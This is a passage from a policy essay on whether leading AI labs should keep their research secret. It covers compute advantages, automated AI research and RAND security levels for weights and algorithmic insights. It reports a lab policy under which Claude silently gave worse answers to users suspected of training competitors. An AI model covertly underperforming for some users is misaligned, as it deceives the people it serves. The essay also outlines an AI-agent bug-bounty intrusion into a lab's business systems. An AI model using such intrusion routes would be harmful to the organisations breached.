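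Copying is the most serious obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world. Followers have often grown faster than leaders because they could adopt the leaders' technology. Forethought notes that OpenAI made similar models much easier to build just by announcing its o1 reasoning model with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. Products spread knowledge too. If German workers use an American AI to learn how to build better robots, the robots and much of the know-how stay in Germany. Forethought therefore concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world only through a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. It would have to block sales that would make it richer and keep its own companies from competing to make them.

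A commenter on LessWrong's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* objects that leaks will fall sharply once AI does the research, because no human will know the important secrets. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo. That is a big assumption, because other countries would see that the nation was about to dominate them.

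If Forethought is right, secrecy about research would be a small part of what the leader needed to pull ahead. A lab that hides its training methods but sells robots and AI services around the world still helps other economies keep up.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from the summer of 1945 until August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Few countries have had such a clear lead in such an important technology. Yet the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, supported a communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States moved bombers to Britain as a warning, but it kept West Berlin supplied by flying in food and coal.

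The monopoly achieved so little partly because the United States had a secret method for making atomic bombs but few actual bombs, only about 50 in the middle of 1948. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

The United States also lacked the political will to use its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet bomb project, which only force or a credible threat of it could have done. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb, but President Truman did not adopt that policy. American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. A government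 that planned to use its lead at the last moment would have waited too long.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because a strong AI model, unlike a bomb, may help to build its successor. A lab can also copy its model onto as many chips as it has, so it might never face the shortage that limited the United States in 1948. American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* adds that nuclear weapons gave only temporary advantages, whereas AI can strengthen every sector from finance to logistics. But a technology with so many uses can also spread in many ways.

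Dominance is harder now in another respect, because China has hundreds of nuclear weapons with which to answer an ultimatum, while the Soviet Union had none in 1945. The American nuclear monopoly may still have discouraged Stalin from going further in Europe, so a lead can be valuable without being decisive. But it did not stop a determined Soviet Union from catching up, even though the United States had the one weapon that might have prevented it.

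### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government, do not assume that the AI race will have a decisive winner. In their Foreign Affairs essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing to the frontier. The combinations of answers give eight possible worlds, each calling for a different American strategy.

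| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence, China racing** | Possibly a secret national effort like the Manhattan Project | Keep racing, but prepare defences for when others catch up |
| **Superintelligence, China not racing** | Guard the frontier, give allies access and slow down for safety | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| **AI levels off, China racing** | Protect models, but concentrate on getting them into wide use | Release or widely license safe versions |
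| **AI levels off, China not racing** | Use a comfortable lead for safety and public benefit | Compete on adoption; open models probably dominate |

The third premise fits best where superintelligence is possible and catching up is hard. Even there, Sullivan and Feldman treat a permanent lead as the extreme case. They write that if AI levels off and is easy to copy while China races, "secrecy would offer little return" and releasing some systems may be better, because people would then run them on American or allied platforms.

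Their second question matters most for openness, and the answer depends on why catching up is hard. If rivals lack chips, they can't do much with a published method, so publishing it does little harm to the leader's position. If they have the chips and expertise but would need years to find the method, secrecy helps the leader a lot. If they would find or steal it within months, secrecy helps little. The case for closure therefore requires that secrecy be what makes catching up hard.

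Sources also differ on what kind of AI progress China is pursuing. Anthropic describes Chinese labs as chasing the frontier, while Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers, constrained by industry conditions and guided by government policy, are pursuing other kinds of progress. One is embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and drones. According to CSET's *Compete*, the Chinese see it partly as another path to AGI. American secrecy about language models would protect less of the US lead if AGI came by that path.

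Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy in the others and favour policies they can reverse. Openness does badly on reversibility because nobody can withdraw a published method. But a lab can stop publishing new methods, so it can reverse a general policy of openness more easily than any single release.

### Who gains power when research is open

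Bostrom shared the view of OpenAI's founders that openness makes a monopoly by a small group less likely. When methods are public, the main advantage left is computing power, which people can buy and governments can partly control. Power after AGI would then roughly follow the wealth and power people and countries already have. With closed research, a company or a few individuals might make a crucial discovery that nobody else knew about.

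How much publishing algorithms would even out the race depends on who owns the chips. Bostrom wrote in 2016 that computing power was fairly widely distributed. If the United States is on course to have 11 times as much computing power as China, and a few companies own most of it, those companies would stay far ahead of everyone else even if every algorithm were published.

Bostrom identified a case in which openness has the opposite effect. Suppose the world already has enough chips for superintelligence, a situation known as a hardware overhang, and lacks only one idea. If all earlier ideas are public, a small group could supply the last one and win. If research is closed, every group has to find all the ideas itself, which strongly favours large groups.

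In a simple model by Bostrom, *p* is a small group's chance of finding any one idea in time and *q* is a large group's. If success takes *k* independent ideas, the large group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed. If the small group has a 9.5% chance of finding each idea, a group ten times its size, working at the same rate per person, has a 63% chance. The large group is then about 13,000 times as likely to find all five ideas in a set of five, but only 6.6 times as likely to find the last one if the other four are public. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out the cost of training. But it shows why openness protects against capture by a small group when chips are scarce and may encourage it when they are plentiful.

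Bostrom saw some value in a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, because a world with many independent powers may eventually destroy itself if some future weapon is much easier to use than to defend against. A singleton could be a dictatorship, but it could also be an agreement in which many people have a say, so the need for coordination is not in itself a reason to help one lab or country win.

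### From a single prize to a shared one

The case for secrecy weakens as more of the benefit goes to everyone regardless of who finishes first. Take two rival countries, one of which has an 80% chance of finishing first if it keeps its methods secret. If it publishes them, its chance falls to *p*, but outside improvements and wider use make AI 10% more valuable overall. A share *w* of that value goes to the winner, and the countries split the rest equally. The first country can then expect

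with secrecy: 0.8*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*)

with publication: 1.1 × [*pw* + 0.5(1 − *w*)]

These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier model of secrecy.

| Chance of winning after publication | Secrecy is better if the winner's share exceeds |
|---|---|
| 60% | 26% |
| 70% | 63% |
| 75% | never |

The third premise is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify secrecy. Secrecy can be the better choice even if most of the benefit is shared, provided that publication greatly reduces the leader's chance of winning. If publication reduces that chance only from 80% to 75%, publishing is better even if the winner takes everything.

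The calculation includes only one country's interests. For the world as a whole, the winner matters only if one country would make worse use of AI or build it less safely than the other.

Governments and labs can also change how much of the benefit goes to the winner. Bostrom argued that if developers expect to share fully in the benefits even if they lose the race, they have less reason to put speed before safety and can cooperate more easily. A plan to stop sharing research as AI nears transformative capability would undermine that expectation.

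In AI 2040's *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's preferred future, the world agrees to delay superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Countries also choose to enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of nuclear deterrence aimed at computing power. A short time to AGI doesn't by itself lead the group to favour secrecy, because its plan removes the race that makes secrecy attractive. But publishing all research depends on the agreement. A country that published everything while its rival kept racing in secret would give up part of its lead without any assurance that the rival would share the benefits.

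## What outside researchers add once AI does the research

A lab that keeps its methods secret gives up the improvements outsiders would have made. The fourth premise of the case for closure is that this loss stops mattering once AI does the research. When Aschenbrenner called for a lockdown in 2024, nobody could test the premise, because automated researchers did not exist. By late 2026, the leading labs were using AI for enough of their work to make a partial test possible.

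If only one lab stops sharing its research, it loses only the work that outsiders would have built on its methods. If every frontier lab stops, each lab's automated researchers have to replace the contributions of its best-equipped competitors as well as those of universities.

### How far the labs have automated research

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, divide AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do next. AI has taken over most of the first. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time, and by November its Claude models were writing more than 90% of the code the company adopted. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Google reports some use of AI in almost all its coding, technical design and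 generation of research ideas, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*). OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). The system carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI wants a full automated researcher by March 2028.

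People still make most decisions. They choose research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* the UK government's AI Security Institute published on November 30. Senior staff also approve the most consequential steps, such as deploying a new model.

These figures come from the companies, which each use their own measures. Most of the figures measure how much the agents do, which can include a workday spent on something of little value. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, and that finding is a better guide to the agents' value.

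### Labour, replication, tools and people

An open research community supplies labour, replication, tools, trained people, new ideas and independent judgement. Labour is the easiest of these to replace. In April 2026 Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* measures success as the share of a performance gap that each team closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, and the computing power cost about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. But the agents designed every experiment, so a lab with a well-defined problem no longer needs volunteers to work on it.

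AI can also do much of the routine work of replication. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results when given its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. Rerunning a paper's code catches mistakes in reporting, but it won't reveal that the experiment was a poor test of the idea. Somebody has to design a different experiment to find that out, and a second team is more likely to do so if it doesn't share the first team's assumptions.

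Outsiders were still building useful tools in 2026. Intology, an AI company, makes Locus, a system that organises the work of an existing model on long research tasks. Import AI (2026) reports its results on PostTrainBench, which measures how well an AI agent can improve an open-weight model through further training. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 34.1% on its own and 44.7% with Locus, which put it ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 at 41.8%. The gain of 10.6 points is almost as large as Opus 5's lead without Locus over the best model of March 2026, which scored 23.2%.

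Intology's work with Opus 5 is good evidence that outsiders sometimes find improvements to a lab's models before the lab does, or at least release them first, since Anthropic may have had something similar in house. It is weaker evidence for openness, because Intology needed access to Opus 5, which Anthropic sells, but did not need to know how Anthropic had trained it. A lab that publishes nothing can still get this kind of outside help as long as it keeps selling its best models, but it would lose that help if it kept them for internal use.

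The supply of trained people matters less in a short contest. Bostrom noted that freedom to publish helps a lab recruit, but a lab with thousands of agents needs fewer recruits. Labs will eventually run short of people with good judgement if beginners stop getting practice at research. Anthropic's employees usually start with tasks that someone else has specified and learn over the years to decide which problems are worth working on, and agents now do many of those early tasks. But the people who already have good judgement will still be there in two or three years.

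### The substitution argument

New ideas are harder to replace than labour, but an outside idea may be worth little to a lab that already has more ideas than it can test. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate that if AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs, one frontier developer's current computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Aschenbrenner thought there were only thousands of strong academic AI researchers. Adding 5,000 people to a workforce of five million would increase it by 0.1%, and some of them would duplicate work AI agents were already doing.

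Computing power for experiments would remain scarce. Suppose a lab can rank its ideas correctly and has enough chips to test the best ten. An outside idea helps only if it beats the tenth-best idea the lab already has. If the value of ideas is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and the lab has *N* ideas of its own, then

expected gain from one more idea ∝ 1 / ((*N* + 1)(*N* + 2))

When the lab goes from 100 ideas to 10,000, the gain from an outside idea falls by a factor of nearly 10,000.

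That result depends on the even spread, where the lab soon has ten ideas close to the maximum and nobody can improve on them much. If there is instead no maximum, and ideas twice as valuable are four times as rare, the same hundredfold increase cuts the gain from an outside idea by a factor of only about ten, because that idea always has some chance of being far better than anything in the lab.

AI research has probably advanced through both rare new ideas and routine improvements. Anthropic counts the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, among a few ideas that changed the field and came years apart. In between, researchers mostly made a system larger, saw what broke and fixed it. The argument that AI can substitute for outside researchers works well for these routine improvements. It works less well for ideas as important as the transformer, but a contest that lasts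 a year or two may end before anyone finds another one.

Outsiders also run experiments on their own computers, which the argument leaves out. A lab with plenty of ideas but too few chips should value an outsider's test result more than a suggestion. How much more depends on whether small experiments predict what will work in the largest models, since few outsiders can afford large experiments. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but a small experiment may reveal little about what works at the frontier.

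### Bostrom's model with an automated workforce

The substitution argument treats a million agents as a million researchers. Bostrom's simple model of a race for several ideas is useful for seeing what happens if they are less varied than that. If each researcher independently finds a given idea at a rate of *r* per year, *n* researchers who share their work for *y* years have a chance *p* of finding it:

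*p* = 1 − e^(−*nry*)

When *ry* is 0.1, one researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding each idea and ten together have a 63% chance, so the ten are 12,900 times as likely to find all five ideas in a set.

Although the ten are far more likely than the individual to find all five ideas, their chance is still only 10%. With 90 more researchers, it rises to 99.98%. A closed lab of ten therefore has much to gain from publishing its work, if that brings in 90 outsiders who share what they find. But it could get the same benefit without publishing by using 90 agents as good as its own staff, and outsiders would then have almost nothing to add.

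This calculation assumes that the agents search independently, but agents running on the same model have learned the same things from the same data. Suppose a needed idea has a chance *s* of lying in a blind spot that every copy shares. The lab then has a 1 − *s* chance of finding each idea, however many copies it runs. The table compares such a lab with one that also has help from ten outside researchers, assuming the outsiders have the usual 63% chance of finding an idea the copies miss. The values of *s* are invented because nobody has measured the real one.

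| Chance that an idea lies in the blind spot | Unlimited copies find all five ideas | Copies and ten outsiders find all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 90% | 96% |
| 5% | 77% | 91% |
| 20% | 33% | 68% |

With a 20% blind spot, adding ten outsiders doubles the chance of success, while adding a million more copies of the AI doesn't change it. If the blind spot is 2%, outsiders raise the chance by six percentage points, and a lab might reasonably decide that this gain doesn't justify the risk of helping a rival.

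Some evidence from Anthropic suggests that people and models miss different things. The company's engineers had missed the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai, and it found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of those bugs. That supports combining human and AI reviewers, but a lab can do this with its own employees. It needs outsiders only for what both its staff and its models overlook.

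Outside researchers don't necessarily think differently from those inside a lab. Bostrom warned that AI systems built from one template could all share a flaw, and that open development might make this more likely by encouraging labs to use the same code and algorithms. A university team that works with Claude has whatever blind spots Claude has, and a team whose model was trained on Claude's outputs may have inherited some of them. Other frontier labs might be the most useful outsiders because they have trained different models and can test ideas at full scale, but they are also the rivals from whom the lab wants to hide its work.

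### When outsiders have AI too

AI makes outsiders more productive too. Suppose everyone in Bostrom's model gets ten times as much done in the same period. The lone researcher's chance of finding each idea rises from 9.5% to 63%, and the group of ten becomes almost certain to find it. The group was 12,900 times as likely as the individual to find all five ideas, and is now only about ten times as likely, because the group could already find most of them and the individual could not.

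Two things could restore the advantage. If the contest also ends ten times sooner, everyone has the same chances as before, and the group is again 12,900 times as likely to succeed. Outsiders are also unlikely to get the same boost as a lab. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the companies have stronger models than the public and loosely estimates that they run them on 10,000 times as much computing power.

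When a shared pool lacks only the last of five ideas, ten researchers working at the original pace have a 63% chance of finding it in time, compared with at most 100% for a lab with unlimited independent agents. The lab will very probably still find it first, because it searches much faster. But the ten researchers, who would have had only a 10% chance of finding all five ideas alone, become a serious source of the fifth. This is also why a lab that wants to win has less reason to contribute to the pool as its own workforce grows.

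### Judgement as the bottleneck

If agents produce results faster than anyone can evaluate them, people with good judgement become more valuable. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that about 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for human input. Infinitely fast agents would shorten such a session by only a fifth, while instant answers from people would make it five times as fast. The waiting slows research by less than this implies, because employees can run several sessions at once, but it does show that human input is the main source of delay within a session.

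Outsiders can't remove this delay, because the agents' questions concern unpublished work. They could help with slower decisions, such as which findings to believe and which lines of research to abandon. Kantrowitz thought secret projects made such decisions badly because powerful people defended their mistakes. This problem may persist even when AI does the research, because the managers who direct it still have careers to protect.

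AI is getting better at judgement too. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course and asked its models what they would have done next. The best model of November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher 51% of the time, and its successor in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the scores don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. Another copy of Claude graded the suggestions. Knowing how each session had turned out helped it grade them, but if the two copies shared a mistaken view of what good research looks like, the mistake would have been scored as a success.

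Computers can check formal mathematical proofs, so it matters much less who or what found them. AI and an expert collaborated on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Mills reported, but the expert worked for Anthropic. A company that needs mathematical judgement can hire a mathematician without sharing its model.

AI research is harder to check than mathematics but easier than most sciences. An AI agent can change a training program and measure the effect within hours. It can't as easily find out whether the change will help a model a thousand times larger, or whether a higher test score reflects a more capable model. Outside researchers' judgement is probably most valuable on the questions that are hardest to check, which include questions of safety.

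### Leaked ideas and rediscovered ideas

Automating research makes secrecy more valuable in one way and less valuable in another. A rival with capable AI can put a leaked method to use much faster, but it can also rediscover the method sooner without a leak, so keeping the method secret delays the rival for less time.

In Bostrom's model, a leak leaves a rival with one fewer idea to find, which multiplies its chance of success by 1/*p*, where *p* is its chance of finding each idea. A leak makes success 10.5 times as likely if *p* is 9.5%, but only 1.6 times as likely if *p* is 63%. A rival with 100 researchers' worth of labour hardly benefits. A leak therefore helps a weak rival most, as long as it has the chips to use what it learns.

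How fast each side works also matters. For a method that a rival would need 24 months to rediscover at the ordinary pace of research, the last column shows how many months of ordinary progress the leader makes before the rival rediscovers it.

| Leader's pace | Rival's pace | Time to rediscovery | Leader's progress in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 24 months | 24 months |
| 10 times | Ordinary | 24 months | 240 months |
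| 10 times | 5 times | 4.8 months | 48 months |
| 10 times | 10 times | 2.4 months | 24 months |

If AI makes both sides' research ten times faster, a secret protects as much progress as before, but for only a tenth of the time. The secret becomes more valuable if the leader can automate its research and the rival can't. Aschenbrenner's case for guarding secrets is therefore stronger against a rival that has fallen behind in AI than against one whose automated researchers are nearly as good.

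Rivals will probably rediscover some kinds of secret much sooner than others. Anthropic regularly gives its models a program that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. In May 2025 its best model made the program about three times as fast. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Speedups like these, which an agent can find by trying many changes and timing each one, should be hard to keep secret. A method whose value becomes clear only in a very expensive training run should stay secret for longer, because extra agents don't make the run cheaper.

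Anthropic's redactions from METR's report suggest that the company still thinks its knowledge would help competitors. It would have had less reason to insist on the redactions if it expected everyone else to make the same discoveries within weeks, although companies also tend to guard information out of habit.

### The case for a research commons

Advocates of open research can accept much of this and still argue that the comparison is unfair, because outsiders contribute little partly because they lack computing power and access. The essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* points out that the universities behind many of the founding breakthroughs of modern AI can barely get access to the systems that grew out of them. It proposes a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, in which people from many institutions would share frontier-scale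 computing power, the best models and professional support. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry letter of July 2026, similarly asks policymakers to give researchers more computing power and to fund shared data sets and tools.

Such a commons would answer the substitution argument at its weakest point. It would have its own chips, so it could offer the labs tested results as well as suggestions. According to the essay, it could not match the largest labs' budgets, but relative scarcity might lead it to architectures and safety methods that they overlook. That is plausible, because a lab with billions of dollars of chips has little reason to look for methods that don't need them. If the commons also trained its own models on different data, it would be less likely to share the labs' blind spots.

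The argument becomes stronger if AI progress levels off before anyone builds a fully automated researcher. The labs would then have plenty of labour but lack the rare idea that could restart progress, so they would gain more from many independent groups trying different things than from another million agents trying variations on the same approach.

Time is the main difficulty. Somebody would have to raise the money, obtain the chips and recruit the staff for a commons, and OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI meets that target, a commons that opened in 2029 would be too late to supply ideas for building the automated researcher, though it might still matter a great deal for safety and for the distribution of power.

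Outsiders also depend on the labs for the best tools. Anthropic had a policy under which Claude could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. It reversed the policy after researchers objected, but the essay's complaint is that Anthropic could make that choice for everyone else. A commons could avoid the problem by using open-weight models, which in 2026 were about six months behind the best closed ones. That lag is tolerable at the ordinary pace of progress. But if the labs' research speeds up tenfold and the open models stay six months behind, researchers in the commons would be using tools that lag by the equivalent of five years of progress at today's pace.

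## Whether algorithmic secrets and model weights can be kept

The fifth premise of the case for closure is that a lab can keep its work from serious rivals without giving up too much. A lab that stops publishing loses outside help even if its secrets leak. Aschenbrenner wanted to protect both the weights of the best models and the methods for making them, but the methods are much harder to guard.

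### A large file and a short conversation

Weights are easier to guard than algorithmic secrets because the file is so large. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy two terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours. If the only cable out of the building carries one megabit per second, copying takes about six months, and the lab has a good chance of noticing. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a physical limit of this kind because it would hold even if every other defence had failed.

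The more heavily a lab uses its model, the looser the limit has to be. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August 2026. If each writes 200 bytes of text a second, together they need six megabytes a second. A thief who took over a connection that fast could move the two terabytes in about four days. A lab could compress the text or keep more of the agents' work next to the model, but a very busy model would still need a fairly fast connection.

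A slow cable doesn't protect ideas. A 2,000-word description of a training method would pass through the one-megabit cable in about a tenth of a second, and an employee could just remember it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied the problem for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, with the help of 20 experts. Their report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, points out that a lab's methods exist in code, documents and messages, on screens and in people's memories. Some are hard to steal, such as a training system that runs to tens of thousands of lines of code. But the researchers saw no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how hard it is to steal. Experts at their workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

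### The five security levels

The usual scale for AI security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for RAND in 2024. Each level of the scale describes the attacker that a lab should be able to stop. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a lab, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

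| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and the lab's own staff | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
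| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Even level 5 does not guarantee security, since RAND defines it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by leading states. Nevo and colleagues found that the experts they consulted disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder such an operation.

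In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel scale for protecting ideas, along with a list of 44 attack methods. A lab can be at different levels on the two scales, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. The first two levels for ideas are mostly ordinary good practice. Researchers begin to notice the restrictions at level 3, where the lab divides its research into formal compartments, monitors employees for unusual behaviour and bans personal devices from AI research.

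Labs don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated informally that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, while a few might have started on level 4 and some were much lower. Labs have probably improved since then, but none is likely to have reached level 5 in 2026, because commercial AI chips still lack some of the protections it requires.

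### What level 5 requires

Under the March 2026 draft standard, a lab would develop and run its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. It would keep the weights in even more isolated areas, each within a single building, and run only code it had tested and signed there. Researchers could not experiment interactively in those areas. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because large amounts of data would have to be moved between the areas on encrypted disks.

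The buildings would follow the rules for US intelligence facilities, with shielding against radio emissions, interlocking doors, no wireless devices and almost no windows. At least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times, and anyone without that clearance would need an escort. The chips would have to protect the model even from the computer that hosts them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the host's processor for this, and commercial designs generally aren't built to stop attackers who can physically reach the hardware. Chipmakers need years to add such features.

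Protecting ideas at this level puts more restrictions on people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include bans on remote work, limits on travel and possibly living quarters on site. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which is awkward because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Even at Level 4, staff would have to report relationships and submit publications for review, and the lab would stop using AI coding assistants that run on another company's computers.

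Aschenbrenner's estimate of a 10% slowdown looks too low for these conditions. Thiergart said in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would reduce productivity prohibitively. She also warned that labs employ many foreign researchers and that US security clearances take too long for the industry. If level 5 stopped every leak but slowed a lab to 60% of its normal pace, it would be worthwhile only if rivals would otherwise obtain more than 40% of the lab's advances. RAND's experts mostly agreed that the highest levels would reduce productivity a lot, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

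A private company also has too little reason to pay for level 5. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the country rather than the company. It concludes that only the government has the necessary powers and facilities. The think tank IFP has published a proposal for a national sprint towards level 5.

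The group behind the draft standard wants level 5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, and wants labs to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. It designed the standard mainly for a lab that is close to fully automating its research. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, and Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman one in 2027. The second and fifth premises are therefore in tension, because the less time remains before AGI, the more a leak could matter and the less likely it is that anyone will have built the defences to prevent one.

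### How knowledge leaves a lab

Algorithmic secrets often leave a lab when someone changes jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees among the few weaknesses that even the least capable attackers can exploit. California, where most American frontier labs are based, does not let employers enforce ordinary non-compete clauses. A confidentiality agreement can forbid a researcher to take documents, but the researcher will still remember which experiments failed.

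The number of people who know a secret matters a great deal. If *n* people know it and each has a chance *h* per year of passing it to a rival, whether by changing jobs, talking carelessly or selling it, the chance that it lasts *t* years is

(1 − *h*)^(*nt*)

The table uses two invented values of *h*.

| People who know | One year, *h* = 1% | Three years, *h* = 1% | One year, *h* = 5% | Three years, *h* = 5% |
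|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 60% | 21% |
| 30 | 74% | 40% | 21% | 1% |
| 300 | 5% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

Cutting the number of people who know a secret from 300 to 30 lowers the risk of a leak about as much as making each person ten times less likely to talk. RAND therefore treats compartmentalisation as the central defence for algorithmic secrets. Aschenbrenner thought only dozens of people needed the details of a given breakthrough. Thirty fairly discreet people have a good chance of keeping a secret for one year, but will probably not keep it for three.

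Some employees take secrets deliberately. In March 2024 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, for allegedly moving AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese AI companies. Thiergart described the material as more than 500 documents about chip design. The documents would have been useful to a rival even though they included no model.

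On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, and prosecutors charged the engineer with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement doesn't cover conversations in the room, which are the most likely way for a research idea to leak. The criminal complaint doesn't say what the engineer might have wanted to do with any recordings.

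Later that month, news broke that a security start-up called Cathedral had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding security flaws. Within 12 hours, its AI agents found a way in through other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales and administration. Abdullahi (2026) covered the intrusion in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, and 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) gives a detailed account in Chinese, based on Washington Post reporting.

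Cathedral reached meeting records, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models. Anthropic said the systems also held some business contacts and basic account records, but that Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or any weights. By Anthropic's account, Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and breaking the programme's rules, while Cathedral said it had minimised its access to data. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post, considered the problem significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its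 suppliers better.

The intrusion is consistent with ideas being harder to protect than weights. The weights apparently stayed safe, but an outsider with far fewer resources than a state gained access to discussions among the people who build the models. The intrusion also raises a problem with RAND's scale, which measures attackers by how many skilled people they employ and how much they spend. If AI agents let a small team do the work of a hundred specialists, defences that were adequate for level 3 in 2024 may no longer be. AI also helps defenders. OpenAI said it used its own models to work out where the recorder had come from.

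Rivals can also learn from a model by distilling it, which doesn't require entering the lab. A lab can limit distillation by watching for suspicious accounts, but it cannot eliminate the practice while selling access, because customers pay for the same answers that a rival would copy. The draft standard includes outputs among the things to protect, and its isolated network is for development and internal use. Thiergart was unsure whether a lab at level 5 could serve customers at all.

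Announcing a result can sometimes be enough for competitors to reproduce it. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how the model was trained. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and described its own method openly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. R1's method is fairly simple, which suggests that DeepSeek more likely rediscovered the idea than stole it, though it doesn't rule out a leak. OpenAI could have delayed DeepSeek by keeping o1 private, but it would have had to give up the product.

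### The gap that secrecy was supposed to open

Reasoning models are a good test of Aschenbrenner's forecast that China might be stuck at the data wall without the next training methods. Those methods arrived much as he expected, but a Chinese lab had its own version four months later.

He also predicted that if American labs kept their secrets, they would gain a lead of 10 to 100 times in effective computing power, which counts both the chips and how efficiently the methods use them. In 2026, however, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were only about six months behind.

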